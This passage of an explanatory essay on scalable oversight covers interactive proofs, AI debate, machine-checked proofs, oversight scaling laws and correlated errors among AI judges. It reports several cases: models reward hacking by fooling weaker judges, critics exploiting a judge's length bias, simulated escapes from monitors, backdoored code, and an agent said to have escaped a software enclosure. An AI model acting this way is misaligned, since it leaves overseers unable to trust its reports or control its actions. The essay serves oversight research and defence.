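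A prover who lied about the total has to give a false description in the next round to make the numbers add up. If the descriptions are polynomials of degree 10 or less, a true and a false one can agree at no more than ten points. The verifier picks her number at random from about a trillion, so the lie almost certainly leads to another wrong value, and the prover has to lie again. The last lie is about a value the verifier can calculate herself. Over 100 rounds, the chance that she fails to catch the prover is at most 100 × 10 in a trillion, or one in a billion.

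A verifier can check even more by questioning two provers who can't communicate with each other. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Lund proved soon afterward that MIP = NEXP. MIP is the class of problems that a verifier can settle by questioning several separated provers, and NEXP includes problems whose solutions may be too long for her ever to read in full. Separating the provers helps for much the same reason that police question suspects in separate rooms. A single prover can make up a huge solution during the conversation, fitting each answer to the questions so far. A second prover who doesn't know what the verifier asked the first has to answer as though the solution already existed, and a mismatch between their answers exposes them both.

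The result holds even if the two provers agree on a story beforehand or are copies of one system, as long as they have no contact during the questioning. If they can exchange messages, they count as a single prover, and the verifier can check only what it could check with one. Computer scientists believe this is less than it can check with two separate provers, though nobody has proved it. Drexler's advice to limit communication between AI systems therefore has some mathematical support. Keeping the systems separate is an engineering problem, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

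In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei borrowed from this work when they proposed AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Debate is one of several methods of scalable oversight, which aim to let weaker overseers judge stronger AI systems' work. The judge may be unable to check a long argument, but the opposing system can point to the wrong step, so the judge has to check only that step. With perfect debaters, a judge who can check simple steps could settle any problem in PSPACE.

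Real debates don't meet all the conditions the theorem relies on. The verifier in an interactive proof does exact arithmetic, whereas the judge in a debate may have to decide whether a claim about history or medicine is plausible. A dishonest debater might also make an argument so tangled that not even the honest debater can find the flaw. Researchers have proposed versions of debate to reduce this problem, and others in which the honest side needs only modest computing power even if the dishonest side has vastly more. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) also cites theoretical work in which a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. Debate works like a mathematical proof when the dispute comes down to a step the judge can verify, but otherwise its outcome depends on the judge's skill.

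### What a machine-checked proof covers

AI systems have begun to produce proofs faster than mathematicians can read them. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and in October 2026 it published 722 mathematical manuscripts the model had written. Many came with versions in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A fairly small program within Lean does the final check by applying fixed rules, which doesn't require understanding why the proof works or how the model found it.

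About 42 percent of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because someone had found a sign error in a proof, and it revised 14 others. A human referee can easily miss a sign error in a long calculation, but Lean will normally reject a proof that contains one. OpenAI warned that some results without a Lean version might have problems. In August it had released ten results, all with Lean proofs, and Quartz reported that these contained no steps marked as unproved.

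These proofs are good evidence that people can check the work of a system that is better than they are at a task. But someone still has to check that the theorem in Lean is the one the manuscript claims to prove. A slightly wrong definition can turn a hard problem into an easy one, and Lean will accept a correct proof of the easy one. Reading the statement and its definitions is usually far less work than reading the proof, but it still requires a mathematician. A flaw in Lean's own checking program could also let an invalid proof pass, and a very capable system might look for such a flaw.

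Lean also can't determine whether a result is new or important. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that the independent group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted asks AI laboratories to provide formal proofs whenever possible. But the group says people still have to understand the mathematics and take responsibility for what they publish.

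The same limits apply to checks on AI outside mathematics. Freivalds's test can confirm that C is the product of A and B, but not that these were the right tables to multiply. Engineers can prove that a program never lets an account balance fall below zero, but the program may still send customers' details to a stranger if nobody checked for that. A proof that the 737 MAX's software followed its specification would not have prevented the crashes if the specification let a single faulty sensor push the plane's nose down.

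Nobody can write a complete specification for much of the work people want from AI. A hospital can require proof that a scheduling program never assigns a surgeon to two operations at once, but before it can require proof that the schedule is fair to patients, someone has to define fairness in a form a computer can check. Even then, an AI system could satisfy the definition while defeating its purpose. Someone still has to judge the schedule, so the capability gap between the checker and the AI system matters again.

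### How oversight changes with the size of the gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how fast skill-dependent checks weaken. They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results. If an overseer's rating is lower than its opponent's by a gap of d points, its expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

The expected score is 36 percent at a gap of 100 points, 24 percent at 200, about 9 percent at 400, and 1 percent at 800.

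The researchers had 14 language models play four games in which one side tries to escape oversight and an overseer tries to stop it. As a rough measure of general ability, they used the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two AI answers. They then estimated how often overseers would succeed against a system rated 400 points higher.

| Game | Overseer's task | As models become more capable | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
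|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers try to identify a secret killer among the players | Both sides improve, the villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge chooses between two debaters' answers | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer looks for a hidden malfunction in a program | Attackers improve much faster than reviewers | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Monitors improve, escaping AIs hardly do | 9.4% |

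Debate looks far better than the other three, but a judge could be right 50 percent of the time by tossing a coin. None of the four figures would be acceptable for a safeguard that had to work.

In Backdoor Code, more capable attackers won more often because they were better at producing working backdoors. Reviewers were no more likely to miss a working backdoor when a stronger model had written it. This is a little reassuring, though the programs were short and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person.

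The estimates assume that people use what Engels and colleagues call nested oversight. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which becomes trusted if it passes and oversees the next. This helps only if the task favors the overseer. Suppose an overseer has a 300-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, and that general ability counts equally for both sides. Against a system 400 points more capable, it is effectively 100 points behind and succeeds 36 percent of the time. Splitting the climb into two steps of 200 points puts the overseer 100 points ahead at each. It wins each step 64 percent of the time and both

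0.64 × 0.64 ≈ 0.41,

or 41 percent of the time. If the task gives the overseer no advantage, a single step succeeds 9 percent of the time and two steps only 6 percent, so the extra step makes things worse.

Engels and colleagues point out that if one failure meant permanent loss of control, the chance of staying in control would shrink exponentially as new models arrived. Even with a 95 percent chance of success for each new generation, at least one failure would be more likely than not by the fourteenth.

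The numbers are rough. The 14 models covered a range of only 274 points, so the figures for a 400-point gap are extrapolations. The researchers told the models to deceive, and a model acting out an escape on instruction may behave differently from one actually trying to escape. The models date from early 2025 or before, and much more capable ones have appeared since. The main lesson is that the same gap in general ability can matter a great deal in one task and much less in another, so developers need to measure its effect on the tasks they care about.

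### Debate experiments in 2026

More recent experiments show more clearly when debate helps. In most earlier experiments that favored debate, the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, so the judge benefited partly from learning what the text contained. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed this advantage by letting the judge see the whole problem. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct.

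Adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, compared with letting the first model argue for its solution unopposed. It had no clear effect in the other two. In one successful pairing, the stronger model could solve 62.5 percent of the puzzles by itself and the judge only 12.5 percent, so debate can help even when the judge is much weaker. Most of the gain came from judges rejecting wrong solutions they would otherwise have accepted. Letting the two sides answer each other produced no measurable further gain.

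Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to test. Often the critic gave the judge something specific, such as an input that would make the program fail. In the unsuccessful pairings, judges checked the solution for themselves much less often after hearing from a critic, as many nurses do when a colleague has already told them the dose. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern fits the theory that a critic helps a weaker judge most when it finds a step the judge can verify.

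Google DeepMind researchers tested whether debate also helps when developers use a judge's verdicts to train a model. This is a harder test because training rewards the model for whatever convinces the judge, including mistakes the judge misses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. The model was learning to fool the judge, which researchers call reward hacking.

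In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, and received a higher reward when the judge approved less of a solution. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent for a model trained on the true answers. The absolute gain is small, but accuracy stayed near its peak instead of declining, which matters when developers have no answer key and can't tell when to stop training. The capability gap was modest, since the judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems on its own. When Kenton and colleagues used an even weaker judge, the model learned to fool it sooner, though letting the model reply to the critic made up for this.

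The critic learned to fool the judge too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won nearly every time, because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which also left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. They think debate training will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless someone restricts them. Developers could stop this trick because they noticed it, but they may miss a subtler one.

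Human judges did better than some AI judges in Carro and colleagues' experiments. People who knew little about ten scientific and technical topics, such as mirror life, chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Accuracy didn't improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer. The debate result is encouraging but easy to overrate, because about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic, so many had an error to correct. With roughly a hundred people in each condition, the final accuracy also isn't clearly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

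Among the AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell, from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that drop may have been due to chance. A company that replaced its human judges with cheaper AI models could therefore lose the benefit of debate without noticing, unless it tested those models on questions with known answers.

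### Models that make the same mistakes

Like other checks, extra AI judges add little if they fail on the same cases. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much more models' errors overlap than expected from their accuracy.

Suppose two models each answer 90 percent of questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 1 percent of questions, and they would be right together or wrong together on 82 percent. If both are in fact wrong on 5 percent, they match on 90 percent. A standard measure divides the extra agreement by the most there could be:

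(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

Zero means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they coincide completely. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to use the probability each model gives to every answer, and to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Among 130 models compared on multiple-choice questions, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. The comparison was between models from different developers, so resemblance among each company's own models doesn't explain the result. Buying a second model from a competitor may therefore provide a less independent check than it used to.

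AI judges also favored models that resembled them. Qwen2.5-72B, judging written answers without an answer key, marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51 percent and the smaller Qwen model 41 percent. Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges they tested gave higher scores to similar models, even after accounting for differences in accuracy. This bias harms oversight most when the reviewer and the system under review make the same mistakes, because the reviewer will tend to approve them.

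Differences between models can also help a weaker overseer teach a stronger system. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones that had specialized in the task. The larger models became more accurate than their teachers on average, and they gained more when the two started with different strengths. These results are correlational, so they don't establish what caused the gains. Goel and colleagues also didn't test whether the trend holds for long written answers or for agents' actions.

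Carro and colleagues' results with panels of AI judges support the same conclusion. After a debate, discussing the question raised the accuracy of seven judges built on different models from 58.3 to 64.3 percent, but slightly lowered the accuracy of seven copies of one model. Copies in the minority gave up correct views more often than incorrect ones. Requiring three copies to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. Human judges did best when the researchers counted their votes and gave more weight to confident ones, which raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. An overseer who wants several opinions should therefore collect them separately, from judges likely to make different mistakes.

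### Which safeguards hold up as the gap widens

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. It also reported that Astra was better aligned, and it treats alignment as the main protection against misbehavior, with monitoring as an additional layer. This approach is reasonable as long as the evidence for good alignment is strong. But much of that evidence comes from people and AI systems monitoring what models do, so it becomes less convincing as models get harder to monitor.

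The evidence favors relying more on proof, and on withholding power from AI systems, as the gap in ability between those systems and their checkers widens. Where someone can state exactly what a system must do, its operator can refuse to accept the work without a proof or a test that doesn't depend on trusting the system. AI makes this more practical, since a system that can write a difficult program may also be able to write a proof that the program is correct. The operator then needs a reliable proof checker and a specification that people understand.

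Withholding a power also protects against harms that nobody knows how to fully specify, but some methods are stronger than others. A system can't use a machine that isn't connected to anything it controls, but it may escape from a software enclosure, as an OpenAI agent did in July 2026. Engineers should therefore prefer simple barriers and assume that a more capable system will find flaws in any complicated one. But companies will be under pressure to grant access whenever a system has performed well for a while.

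Checks that depend on the checker's skill are still useful, because they cover work that nobody can fully specify and because many gaps in ability between checker and system are still small. They work better when critics have to point to something testable, when judges come from different developers, and when the task favors the overseer. But a success rate measured on today's models doesn't reliably predict how the check will perform on the next generation. An operator who relies on such a check needs to measure it again each time the model changes and have another plan for when it fails.

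A city that lets an AI system run its water supply can install a chlorine pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose, which will protect residents however capable the system becomes. It can also demand a proof that the control software never lets the pressure fall below a set level, and keep the key for changing that software in an office with no connection to the system. These safeguards would not show whether the system repairs pipes fairly across the city or wastes money on unnecessary work. People would have to judge that, probably with the help of other AI systems, and their judgment would become less reliable as the system's plans became harder to follow.
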